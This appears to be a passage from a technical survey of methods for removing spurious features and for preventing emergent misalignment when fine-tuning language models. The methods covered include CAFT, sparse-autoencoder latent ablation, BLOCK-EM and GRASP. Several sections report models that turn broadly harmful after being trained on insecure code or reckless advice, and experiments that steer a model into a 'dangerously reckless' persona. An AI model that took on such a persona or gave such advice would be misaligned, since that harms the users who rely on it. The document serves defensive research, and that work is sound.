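Whitening the features before DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Holstege and colleagues point out that DFR already produced much less simple classifiers on those two. Sample size may also matter. The balanced sample comes from the validation set, which for Waterbirds has only 13 waterbirds on land, so a sample with equal groups can hold at most 52 images, compared with 728 for CelebA. A classifier with 2,048 inputs and 52 examples depends heavily on its penalty.

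Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also do without group labels, but they assume that the spurious feature is strong rather than simple. In their model, an example that breaks the correlation lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to its own if

$$(2p - 1)\,B^2 > 1,$$

where $p$ is the share of examples that follow the correlation and $B$ is the size of the spurious feature relative to the task feature. The misplaced examples then reveal the rare groups. The method estimates what each class average would be if its groups were equal in size, learns a scale and a shift for each feature that move the examples towards that average, and retrains the classifier. Because it shrinks spurious features towards a constant, it removes some of the concept as well as the reliance. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary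 training. The two-feature example, with $p = 0.95$ and $B = 1$, narrowly fails the condition, so the method could not count on finding the groups there.

### Changing how the features are pooled

Scaling features one at a time, as Li and colleagues do, can't separate information about the task from information about a concept when both are in the same feature. Chew and Wang argue that in image networks such as ResNet, much of this mixing happens in one step just before the last layer. The network computes several hundred feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly some pattern appears at each location. Global average pooling then replaces every map with its average. If a map responds to feathers in one place and to ripples in another, the average combines the two responses.

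Their remedy, deep attention reweighting or DAR, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If $A_{j,p}$ is the value of map $j$ at location $p$, the pooled feature is

$$h_j = \sum_p a_{j,p}\, A_{j,p}.$$

Average pooling gives all locations the same weight. In DAR, a small attention module computes the weights $a_{j,p}$ from the feature maps of each image, so it can give the water a low weight wherever it appears. The module and a new last layer train together on a small balanced dataset, while the layers that produce the maps stay frozen.

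Chew and Wang directly measured how much a model relies on each feature. Each image in their Dominoes dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. The label is the object in the photograph, but the digit correlates with it. They replaced the photograph with one from another image, kept the digit, and recorded how much the model's output changed. Then they replaced the digit and kept the photograph. The table gives the photograph's share of the total effect.

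| Model | Effect due to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Trained on data without the correlation | 95.6% |
| Ordinary training on biased data | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| DAR retrained to predict the digit | 6.1% |

DFR removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit, and DAR removed nearly all of it. The last row shows that the digit remained available in the frozen maps, since the same procedure could make the network depend almost entirely on it. The version of DFR that retrains a convolutional layer has more trainable weights than DAR, so extra weights don't explain DAR's advantage.

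A linear readout can sometimes separate concepts that are mixed within features. If one feature is $x_1 + x_2$ and another is $x_1 - x_2$, their sum contains only $x_1$. But the readout needs enough differently mixed features, and enough balanced examples to find weights that cancel the concept. In the biased network, single locations in a map usually responded almost entirely to either the digit or the photograph, so choosing locations separated them more easily.

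The gains in accuracy are smaller than the change in reliance. On images that break the correlation, DAR scored 79.0% to DFR's 75.6% on Dominoes, 74.6% to 73.3% on Waterbirds, and 97.4% to 96.2% on CelebA. The networks started from random weights. On Dominoes, the DAR network relies almost exclusively on the photograph but still misclassifies a fifth of these images, probably because its earlier layers learned poor features for photographs, which removing reliance on spurious features can't fix.

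DAR also needs the task and the concept to appear in different places. Chew and Wang found that DAR did about as well as DFR on coloured digits, where the colour covers the same pixels as the shape. DAR might gain equally little over DFR with a persona that affects the wording of a whole reply.

### Editing weights directly

Two further methods edit the trained weights without retraining the model they edit. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, work on CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared space. CLIP can classify an image without any task training by finding the class description nearest to it. Its image encoder is a transformer, and each attention head in it uses a matrix to turn what it reads from other image patches into what it adds to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

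$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Channel $i$ measures the activation along $u_i$ and writes the result along $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$.

To find out what a channel writes, Gentile and colleagues approximate $v_i$ by a sum of a few text embeddings from a large vocabulary. One channel, for instance, yields "ocean beach" and "surf culture". They then use a language model to pick out the channels that concern the background, and set the strengths of those channels to zero. None of these steps requires images.

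On Waterbirds, the edit raised CLIP's overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% and its worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number of channels at random lowered both slightly, to 72.0% and 45.1%. Deleting whole attention heads, an older approach, gave 81.8% and 68.0%. The edit would presumably hurt a task such as recognising places, because the deletion applies to every image.

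This edit removes part of the background concept as well as the model's reliance on it. It stops certain heads from writing background information, but it doesn't project the directions $v_i$ out of the residual stream, so other heads and layers can still write along them. A probe might still find the background in CLIP's output. The class descriptions, which serve as CLIP's readout, stay fixed, and the higher worst-group accuracy suggests that the background now affects CLIP's predictions less.

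Hakemi and colleagues make a much smaller edit, changing a single last-layer weight for a class. They first copy the network and train the copy's last layer to predict the spurious feature, such as the background. A score based on activations and gradients then picks out the connection that matters most for this prediction, and they edit the same connection in the original network. If $w$ is the vector of last-layer weights for a class and $w_j$ is the chosen weight, its new value is

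$$w_j' = -\,r\,\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j} + (1 - r)\,w_j,$$

where $r$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the edit.

Hakemi and colleagues describe this as neutralising the feature, but the formula usually does more than set the weight to zero. The new weight is zero when $r = w_j^2 / (1 + \lVert w \rVert^2)$, and any larger $r$ reverses its sign. The best settings were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in per cent. One weight out of 2,048 would rarely be large enough to keep its sign at those settings. The edited connection therefore probably counts against the class it used to support, which offsets the influence the background still has through the other weights. The features don't change, so a new classifier could still use the concept.

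The results are good for such a small change. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.2% on Waterbirds and 84.9% on CelebA, close to DFR's 92.9% and 88.3%. Average accuracy fell to 95.1% and 90.3%, a drop similar to DFR's. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images in which the animals' usual surroundings change between training and testing, average accuracy rose from 72.9% to 78.4% and worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 78.3%.

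Hakemi and colleagues list the method as needing no group annotations, which is only partly right. Finding the connection requires examples labelled for the spurious feature, and their rule for choosing $r$ requires group labels, because it stops when a different group becomes the worst-performing one. For CelebA, they also trained the copy on 202,599 portraits. The training and validation sets together contain only 182,637, so they seem to have used the test portraits to find the connection, though only with gender labels.

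A single connection can also be too coarse a unit. In a preliminary test, Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, then tried to make it forget each digit in turn. This worked for every digit except 3, which they suspect shares all its features with 8. A concept that shares all its features with the task would be hard to remove for the same reason.

### Information that has moved

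Last-layer retraining works because a poor readout can hide good features. Similarly, when fine-tuning changes the features themselves, a drop in the old classifier's accuracy does not show whether information was lost. If training rotates the activations, the old classifier reads the wrong directions and its accuracy collapses, but a linear map could undo the rotation and restore every prediction. If training instead sets a direction to zero, accuracy can fall in the same way, but no map can recover information that only that direction carried.

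Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tried to tell the two apart in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. After ordinary training on the second set, accuracy on the first fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They then fitted a linear map from the new activations $h_{\text{new}}$ back to the old ones $h_{\text{old}}$, using training images from the first task:

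$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

The map can only rearrange information that the new activations already contain. If applying it makes classifiers trained on the old activations work again on new images, the information must have survived in a different form.

The linear map restored most of the lost accuracy. Filus and colleagues also looked at changes within tasks, using a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern such as penguins. Many of these directions seemed to disappear after the second task, and the linear map restored a large fraction of them. A small nonlinear map did no better, so most of the recoverable change was linear.

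Recovery was complete only with learning without forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep its old outputs while it learns the new task. With ordinary fine-tuning, some accuracy was not recovered, and in a longer sequence of ten tasks, recovery worsened slightly as more tasks followed. Filus and colleagues found no entirely lost directions, but their criterion was lenient. They counted a direction as lost only if a classifier trained to predict it scored zero on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, so a direction with an F1 of 0.28 counted as decodable. A useful control would be to fit the same map from a network never trained on the first task, because general image features might be enough to predict some of the old directions.

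The photographs contained no planted spurious feature, so the study doesn't show what happens to task-relevant information when fine-tuning favours a shortcut. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on datasets of flowers, pets and birds, both in full and with LoRA, and found that the directions its attention heads write to barely changed. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how strongly a model uses features it already has, though these datasets weren't designed to contain a spurious feature either.

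A developer who has applied one of the erasers can check whether the task signal survived by refitting the readout on balanced data. If the accuracy comes back, the erasure only changed the coordinates. The accuracy wouldn't come back after LEACE in the two-feature example, because no linear map can recover $x_1$ from what is left.

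## Removing or capping a feature's activations during fine-tuning

When the developer can't refit the readout, as with the insecure-code data, they can intervene during fine-tuning. Activation ablation removes the unwanted direction on every forward pass throughout training, so the model has to fit the data without it. A milder intervention keeps the feature but penalises activation above its level in the pretrained model.

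### Training with a direction missing

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to control how a model generalises from narrow data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe CAFT as ablating labelled concept directions from the residual stream during training. According to Nadaf, the directions come from contrasting the base model with a fine-tuned one, so the developer has to train a misaligned model before training a good one.

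Let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for the concept subspace at some layer. During training, the layer's output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

at every token, before any later layer reads it. In Nadaf's implementation, the optimiser differentiates through this projection, so it changes the gradient as well. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the earlier layers receive $(I - QQ^\top)g$. Nothing in training rewards them for having any concept component in the stream when it reaches this layer. A weight matrix that reads $h'$ directly doesn't learn to use the concept component either, because its gradient is the product of an error signal and its input, and the input has no such component. Later layers can still write the direction back into the stream, which is a reason to project at several depths.

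In the two-feature example, ablating the spurious feature $x_2$ after training leaves the least-squares readout's weight on the task feature $x_1$ at 0.58. If $x_2$ is missing throughout training, that weight rises to 0.80, because the readout can use only $x_1$ to fit the labels. Both classifiers make the same decisions here, since only the sign of the score matters. A language model's output depends on how the scores of different tokens compare, so a weaker score can change it. This may partly explain why ablation at inference weakened the bad medical advice in the experiment by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, while ablation during training did not.

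The example also qualifies the claim that ablation deletes what the pretrained model learned, because the deletion is permanent only if the projection stays on in deployment. The readout's weight on $x_2$ gets no gradient, so it stays at its starting value. If that value was zero, the classifier will still ignore $x_2$ after the developer removes the projection. If the pretrained readout already used $x_2$, it will use it again. Even a temporary projection can do damage, because the optimiser may rebuild the missing content in other directions during training, leaving the model with two copies once the projection is removed.

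All of this assumes that the developer knows the right direction. A direction fitted to data in which the feature and the task are correlated will partly align with the task, as it did for the erasers. Ablating it at every step would then remove task information that the optimiser could otherwise use.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as units of removal

One source of candidate directions that doesn't need concept labels is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Filus and colleagues used to follow changes within tasks. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, give the standard form as

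$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry $f_k(x)$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x)\,\lVert d_k \rVert,$$

where the second term keeps most latents at zero on any given input. The factor $\lVert d_k \rVert$ stops the autoencoder from escaping the penalty by shrinking $f_k$ and lengthening $d_k$ to compensate.

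To remove a set $K$ of latents, the developer sets their activations to zero. The reconstruction is never perfect, and replacing $x$ with it would change other things too. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) therefore adds the reconstruction error back, which makes the edited activation

$$x' = x - \sum_{k \in K} f_k(x)\, d_k.$$

Projecting out $d_k$ would remove everything along that direction, including the contributions of other latents that overlap with it. Zeroing the latent removes only its own contribution and changes nothing on inputs where the latent is inactive. If the latents separate the concept from the task, zeroing is much more selective than projection.

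Latents don't always behave as clean units. The row $w_k$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that detects a latent can point in a different direction from $d_k$, and Brzozowski and Chung measure the agreement by the inner product $a_k = w_k \cdot d_k$. Suppose that a developer zeroes one active latent and runs the encoder again on the edited activation. The latent's input to the ReLU is now

$$f_k(x) - f_k(x)\,(w_k \cdot d_k) = (1 - a_k)\, f_k(x).$$

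After removal, a latent with $a_k = 1$ is off, but the encoder still detects a latent with $a_k$ near zero at nearly full strength. Brzozowski and Chung found that the scores form two clusters in all the modern designs they examined, with a substantial fraction of latents near zero. Their training method forces every $a_k$ to equal 1. It also nearly eliminated dead latents, which never activate on any input. In their standard autoencoders with around 4,000 latents, about 20% were dead. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn different latents, so a list of latents to remove is specific to one autoencoder.

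The spurious correlation removal benchmark, part of the *SAEBench* (2025) suite, tests whether a few latents can isolate a spurious feature. The evaluator trains a classifier for a target such as profession on data in which it correlates with another attribute, such as gender. A second classifier, trained to predict gender, then serves to rank the latents by how much they contribute to its prediction. The evaluator zeroes the highest-ranked latents and tests the profession classifier, without retraining it, on data in which profession and gender are balanced. If $A$ denotes accuracy on the balanced data, the score is

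$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that never learned the correlation. A score of 1 means that ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the correlation, and 0 means that it recovers none. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark uses two datasets and removes between 2 and 500 latents, with 10 as the standard number.

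Removing too little and removing too much both lower the score. In the two-feature example, deleting $x_2$ would raise accuracy from 90.2% to 97.7%, for a score of 1. LEACE fitted to the correlated data would lower accuracy to 77.8%, for a score of about −1.7. The benchmark therefore measures the trade-off between removing spurious features and keeping task-relevant information, but only for a fixed classifier, so it doesn't show what an optimiser would do if the same latents were missing during fine-tuning.

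Scores depend on how the autoencoder was made, and better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better score. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that a short extra training stage improved ReLU autoencoders on some other measures of latent quality but notably lowered their scores for spurious correlation removal. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active improved at spurious correlation removal but got worse on other benchmarks. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned autoencoders beat standard ones at every setting on Pythia 160M, a small language model. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly better when about 110 latents or fewer were active at once, and aligned training was better above that. A developer who plans to remove latents should first test how well the chosen autoencoder works for this purpose.

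### Finding a persona before any fine-tuning

CAFT needs a model that has already gone wrong, whereas Nadaf extracts a persona subspace from a model that nobody has yet fine-tuned on bad data. The model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each of 12 prompts in a domain such as medicine, it first writes a reply under a neutral system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. Nadaf then feeds the same reply back through the model twice. One system prompt describes the writer as dangerously reckless, and the other as careful and helpful. At each layer, the difference vector is

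$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{reckless}} - \bar{h}_{\text{careful}},$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average residual-stream vector over the tokens of the reply. The reply is identical in both passes, so $\delta$ can't reflect a difference in its content. It reflects what the model was told about the writer, although the two system prompts can also differ in length and other incidental ways.

Nadaf collected these vectors from 24 middle layers, which gives 288 per domain, and kept the four directions that best summarise them. Medicine, finance, sport and code produced similar subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.513, where 1 means identical and two random subspaces of the same size would score about 0.0008. A similar procedure with contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual, produced a mostly separate subspace, which had an overlap of 0.182 with the persona subspace pooled from the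 four domains.

For the interventions, Nadaf built a separate subspace of at most four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The subspaces were saved before any of the experiment's models were trained, so they cannot merely reflect damage done by fine-tuning. The developer still has to know which trait is unwanted, because the system prompts name it.

Injecting the persona into the untouched model gave evidence that the subspace affects behaviour. Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction at the three layers. When the added vector was 20% of the typical activation length, 5.6% of answers were misaligned. At 30%, 45.4% of answers were misaligned and 98% were still coherent. A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers at either strength.

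### What ablation prevented and what it cost

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with the persona subspace projected out at all three layers, and removed the projection before testing. The share of misaligned answers to questions outside finance fell from 27.7% without the intervention to 0.0% with it, the latter measured over 2,100 answers from three training runs. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherent answers don't explain the drop in misalignment.

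The result held under two variations. The persona subspace overlaps considerably with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so ablation might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf removed the overlap from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was again 0.0%. On a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, ablation lowered the misalignment rate from 25.9% to 0.0%.

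When Nadaf instead ablated the subspace at inference in a model already trained on the financial data, misalignment fell by only 36%, so the timing of the intervention mattered a great deal. Applying the projection to the weight gradient instead of the activations had almost no effect on misalignment, which matters for methods that edit weight updates.

The random control is weaker than it looks. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional stream holds about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, and Nadaf acknowledges that the persona subspace holds much more. A fair control would remove directions that the model uses just as heavily but that are unrelated to persona. The experiment also tested only one random subspace, which all three training runs shared.

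The model also stopped giving risky financial advice, the behaviour it was trained on. Before the experiment, Nadaf had required that narrow adherence, the share of answers in the training domain that show the trained behaviour, fall by no more than 5 percentage points. It fell from 90.2% to 0.0%.

Narrow adherence is measured with the same alignment score as the main result. An answer outside finance counts as misaligned if it scores below the usual threshold of 30, and a financial answer counts as reckless if it scores below 50, so any intervention that makes the model more aligned on every subject will lower both rates. Nadaf therefore doesn't treat the collapse in adherence as independent evidence about the task. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept 100% adherence under the same projection, but this shows little because that model was trained to give answers that score high on alignment.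 The samples also differ in size, with 824 scored financial answers for the ordinary model and 236 for the ablated one.

The model did lose the behaviour, but the cause is uncertain. Nadaf argues that giving reckless financial advice is itself part of the persona, so no method could remove one and keep the other. Alternatively, the projection may have removed the model's ability to write as any character, good or bad. Nadaf proposes testing this by asking the ablated model to portray a bad adviser, but did not run that test on that model.

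A third possibility is that the model did learn the task, but in a form that works only while the projection is on. Throughout training, the later layers received activations with no persona component. At test time the component came back, presumably at the value typical of a careful assistant, and it could have overridden what the weights had learned. The random subspace holds too little of the activation to reveal such an effect. Testing the ablated model on financial questions and measuring its loss on held-out training examples, both with the projection on, would help to show whether this happened. The loss would also show whether the optimiser had found another way to learn the task.

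Ablation doesn't always make the model lose the task. The versions that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared kept most or all of the task performance, though they removed different directions and left some misalignment.

### Capping a latent at its pretrained level

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, don't delete anything from the activations. They choose a small set of sparse autoencoder latents and penalise the model if fine-tuning pushes them in the harmful direction. At each training step, a frozen copy of the base model processes the same text. Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ its activation in the frozen copy. The training loss is

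$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over the tokens of the training replies. The set $K^+$ contains latents that rise when a model becomes misaligned, and $K^-$ contains latents that fall. For a latent in $K^+$, the penalty and its gradient are zero as long as the activation is at or below its level in the base model.

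The difference from ablation appears when the base model already uses the latent. Suppose a latent in $K^+$ represents malicious characters. The following values are invented for illustration.

| Text | Base model | Naive fine-tune | Ablation | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech in a play | 4 | 6 | 0 | about 4 |
| A reply about household budgets | 0 | 3 | 0 | about 0 |

On the budget reply, fine-tuning added all of the feature's activation, and both interventions remove it. On the villain's speech, ablation also deletes the 4 units that the pretrained model used to write the part, while the cap removes only the 2 that fine-tuning added. The frozen model supplies a new reference value for the cap at each token, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance where the concept is legitimate.

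The cap is soft. If raising a latent by one unit would lower the task loss at a rate $g$, the optimiser stops where the marginal penalty equals $g$. The remaining excess over the base level is

$$z_k - z_k^0 = \frac{g}{2\lambda},$$

which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. The forward pass is also the same in training and deployment, so the model never has to cope with the sudden return of a missing component.

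Sparing pretrained content doesn't protect it, because fine-tuning can still lower a latent in $K^+$ without penalty. The base model also supplies reference values only for the training texts, so if those texts contain no plays, nothing directly constrains how the model writes villains.

The penalty also limits a feature's activation without necessarily limiting the model's reliance on it, because later layers could learn to respond more strongly to the same activation. In the main experiments, the penalty acts at layer 20 of 32, and the 12 layers above it train on the task loss alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested freezing those 12 layers, so that they couldn't learn a stronger response. On financial advice, misalignment then fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level, a better trade-off than with all layers trainable.

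### Choosing which latents to cap

The autoencoder Ustaomeroglu and Qu used for their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has about 131,000 latents, and many of them change during fine-tuning without causing misalignment. They narrowed the latents down to 20 in three stages, using 44 prompts on general safety topics that Wang and colleagues had compiled.

1. They fine-tuned one model on bad financial advice without any defence and compared its average latent activations with those of the base model. They kept the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
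2. They steered with each candidate by adding its decoder direction to the activations. A useful latent should make the base model misaligned when they push it one way and repair the misaligned model when they push it the other way. They kept up to 40 latents from each group.
3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining latent and found the largest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. For the main experiments, they discarded latents that couldn't both induce and repair misalignment at these strengths, then took the 20 with the largest repair effect.

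Ustaomeroglu and Qu's causal tests improved the choice of latents. Capping 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and capping the 20 with the largest shifts in the first stage reduced it only partly. The penalty was also much less effective when they randomly swapped latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$ or capped only one of the two groups, so the direction of each change matters as well as the choice of latent.

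They also varied the number of capped latents from 1 to 20. Misalignment dropped sharply at around 13, when they added three latents to a set of ten, but capping those three alone had little effect. The behaviour apparently has several routes through the layer, and the cap works only when it covers enough of them. Several latents can overlap along a single direction, so the persona need not have 13 dimensions.

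Like CAFT, this method requires a misaligned model to select the latents. But the latents Ustaomeroglu and Qu found with financial data also worked when they fine-tuned on other domains, and latents found with health data worked on finance. A developer using the same base model could therefore reuse the published list to prevent this kind of misalignment. For an unrelated problem, such as political slant, the developer would have to search for new latents using a model that shows that problem.

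### Results and comparison with other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through 5,900 examples per domain. Two judge models graded answers to 29 test prompts that were not used to choose the latents. They scored harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as misaligned, and recorded incoherent, off-topic and absurd answers separately. The base model gave no misaligned answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, 21% were misaligned and incoherence was negligible. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent.

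The headline figures are averages over six domains, all with the 20 latents from finance and $\lambda = 13{,}000$. Compared with the naive fine-tune, misalignment fell by 93% and task performance by 4.14% (both relative changes), while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu scored this and other values of $\lambda$ on the same 29 prompts, so a developer who had to choose $\lambda$ in advance might do somewhat worse.

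The task measure is more informative than Nadaf's. In most domains, the task is to give bad advice, and the judges used a separate rubric for each domain. The finance rubric scores how incorrect the advice is and does not penalise it for being unsafe. A model could therefore become fully aligned on general questions and still keep a perfect task score. The high scores show that the capped models usually kept the bad behaviour within its domain, which Nadaf's ablated model did not. The samples were small, with 30 to 100 held-out prompts per domain.

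Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other defences over a range of strengths:

- Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues used in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts.
- Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the activations during training to counteract a shift towards the unwanted trait.
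- Test-time steering leaves training unchanged and pushes the activations away from the trait when the model answers.
- KL regularisation penalises the model's output probabilities for departing from those of the base model.

At a similar level of task performance, BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any of the methods it was compared with, averaged over the six domains. KL regularisation typically lowered task performance more for the same reduction in misalignment. This is expected when the task is to give bad advice, because the base model gives good advice and the penalty therefore opposes the task on every training example. BLOCK-EM restricts only 20 latents and does not constrain the outputs directly.

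The method also substantially reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own autoencoder and latents. Capping at the final layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama worked much less well, though the autoencoder for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model. A larger set of 42 latents even appeared to improve task performance, but the paper reports the gain as 40.37% in the text and 24.65% in a figure caption for the same setting. All the main results come from a single pass through the data, and misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained longer.

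The four defences didn't include activation ablation, so the claim that capping preserves more task performance by sparing pretrained content rests on the form of the loss and on separate experiments with different models, data and measures. A direct test would fine-tune twice with the same 20 latents, holding them at their base level in one run and at zero in the other. If task performance suffered only in the second run, the removal of pretrained content would be the likely cause.

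## Keeping a spurious direction out of the weight updates

Ablation and capping both modify activations, and the developer has to know beforehand which directions or latents to modify. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), which modifies the weight gradient instead. It needs no labels for the spurious feature because it takes the unwanted direction from the weights of a naive fine-tune.

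### Two fine-tunes and one blocked direction

The developer fine-tunes the model twice on the same data.

1. The first run is an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. It produces a weight change $\Delta W$ for every matrix that has an adapter.
2. The developer computes the singular value decomposition of each $\Delta W$ and keeps the pair of unit vectors with the largest singular value, $u$ on the output side and $v$ on the input side. They throw away everything else from the first run.
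3. The second run starts again from the pretrained model. At every step, it replaces the loss gradient $G$ of each matrix with

$$G' = G - (u^\top G\, v)\, u v^\top.$$

The matrix $uv^\top$ maps the input's component along $v$ to an output along $u$. For a weight matrix $W$, the number $u^\top W v$ measures how strongly $W$ does the same, and the projection is meant to keep that number at its pretrained value. $G'$ is the closest update to the original gradient among those that leave the number unchanged.

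The largest model that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained is a 32-billion-parameter coding model with adapters on seven matrices in each of 64 layers. The second run therefore holds 448 numbers fixed, one per matrix. Each matrix has its own $u$ and $v$, and the procedure doesn't check that these pairs all belong to the same feature.

### A two-by-two comparison with ablation

A small example shows how GRASP differs from ablation. Let the pretrained matrix and the naive update be

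$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and take $u$ and $v$ both to be the first coordinate direction, which is within about 10 degrees of the update's true top pair. If the second run learns the other three entries as before, GRASP produces the matrix on the left. Ablating the naive model's output along $u$ produces the one on the right.

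$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 \\ 0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows how much each version writes along $u$ for three inputs.

| Version | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Naive fine-tune | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| GRASP | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Ablation along $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All new writing along $u$ blocked | 2 | 1 | 3 |

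GRASP keeps the pretrained content that ablation deletes. But it also keeps the 0.5 that fine-tuning added from the second input, because it blocks only the route from $v$ to $u$. If both inputs were active in every training example, the second run could return to the naive output of 6.5 by raising the upper right entry from 1 to 4.5. A stricter projection, $G - uu^\top G$, would block all updates along $u$ and give the last row of the table, but it would also block any new task information that has to be written along $u$.

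GRASP fixes weights but doesn't constrain activations, so an earlier layer could learn to send a larger input along $v$. The unchanged weight of 2 would then produce a larger output along $u$. The cap on latents has the opposite weakness, because it limits activations but not the later weights.

### Conditions for finding the right direction

Whether the top pair is the spurious direction depends on how the gradients of the training examples add up. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the gradient from example $i$ at one matrix as a spurious part plus a task part. In the simplest case,

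$$G_i = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top + M + E_i,$$

where $M$ is the average task gradient and $E_i$ is the example's deviation from it. They make three assumptions:

- **Coherence.** The spurious feature pushes the weights along the same matrix $u_S v_S^\top$ in every example. Only the strength $\alpha_i > 0$ varies, with average $\bar\alpha$.
- **Task complexity.** $M$ has $r_T$ singular values of roughly equal size, so that $\lVert M \rVert_{\mathrm{op}} \le \lVert M \rVert_F / \sqrt{r_T}$. The deviations $E_i$ are independent, with mean zero and mean squared norm at most $\tau^2$.
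- **Surprise.** The spurious part is much stronger than the task part and the sampling noise: $\bar\alpha \gg \lVert M \rVert_F$ and $\bar\alpha \gg \tau/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples.

Here $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\lVert M \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest singular value. The argument for task complexity is that a subject has many parts, each of which should change the weights in its own direction. Insecure code, for example, includes database injection, buffer overflows and passwords left in the source. The argument for surprise is that training pushes hardest towards whatever the model assigns low probability. A pretrained model already writes code fairly well, but nothing in an ordinary request makes a hidden saboteur likely, and safety training will have made one even less likely.

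The political dataset violates the first assumption as stated, because 1,022 of its 3,407 documents are neutral, with no slant to learn. The violation matters little because the proof depends mainly on the average strength.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem says that the top pair $u_1, v_1$ of the naive update satisfies

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert M \rVert_F}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

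The proof compares the size of the average gradient along two pairs of directions. Its size along $u_S$ and $v_S$ is at least $\bar\alpha - \delta$, where $\delta$ is an upper limit on what the task and the noise can contribute along any one pair. Its size along the top pair, $u_1$ and $v_1$, is at most $\bar\alpha c + \delta$, where $c$ is the alignment on the left of the formula. The size along the top pair is the largest possible by definition, so $\bar\alpha c + \delta \ge \bar\alpha - \delta$, and rearranging gives the bound.

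Suppose the task gradient is a fifth as large as the spurious gradient and has 16 equal modes. Without the noise term, the bound is then $1 - 2 \times 0.2/4 = 0.9$. More training data shrinks the noise term but not the task term. The task term shrinks only if the task is more varied or the spurious feature is more surprising.

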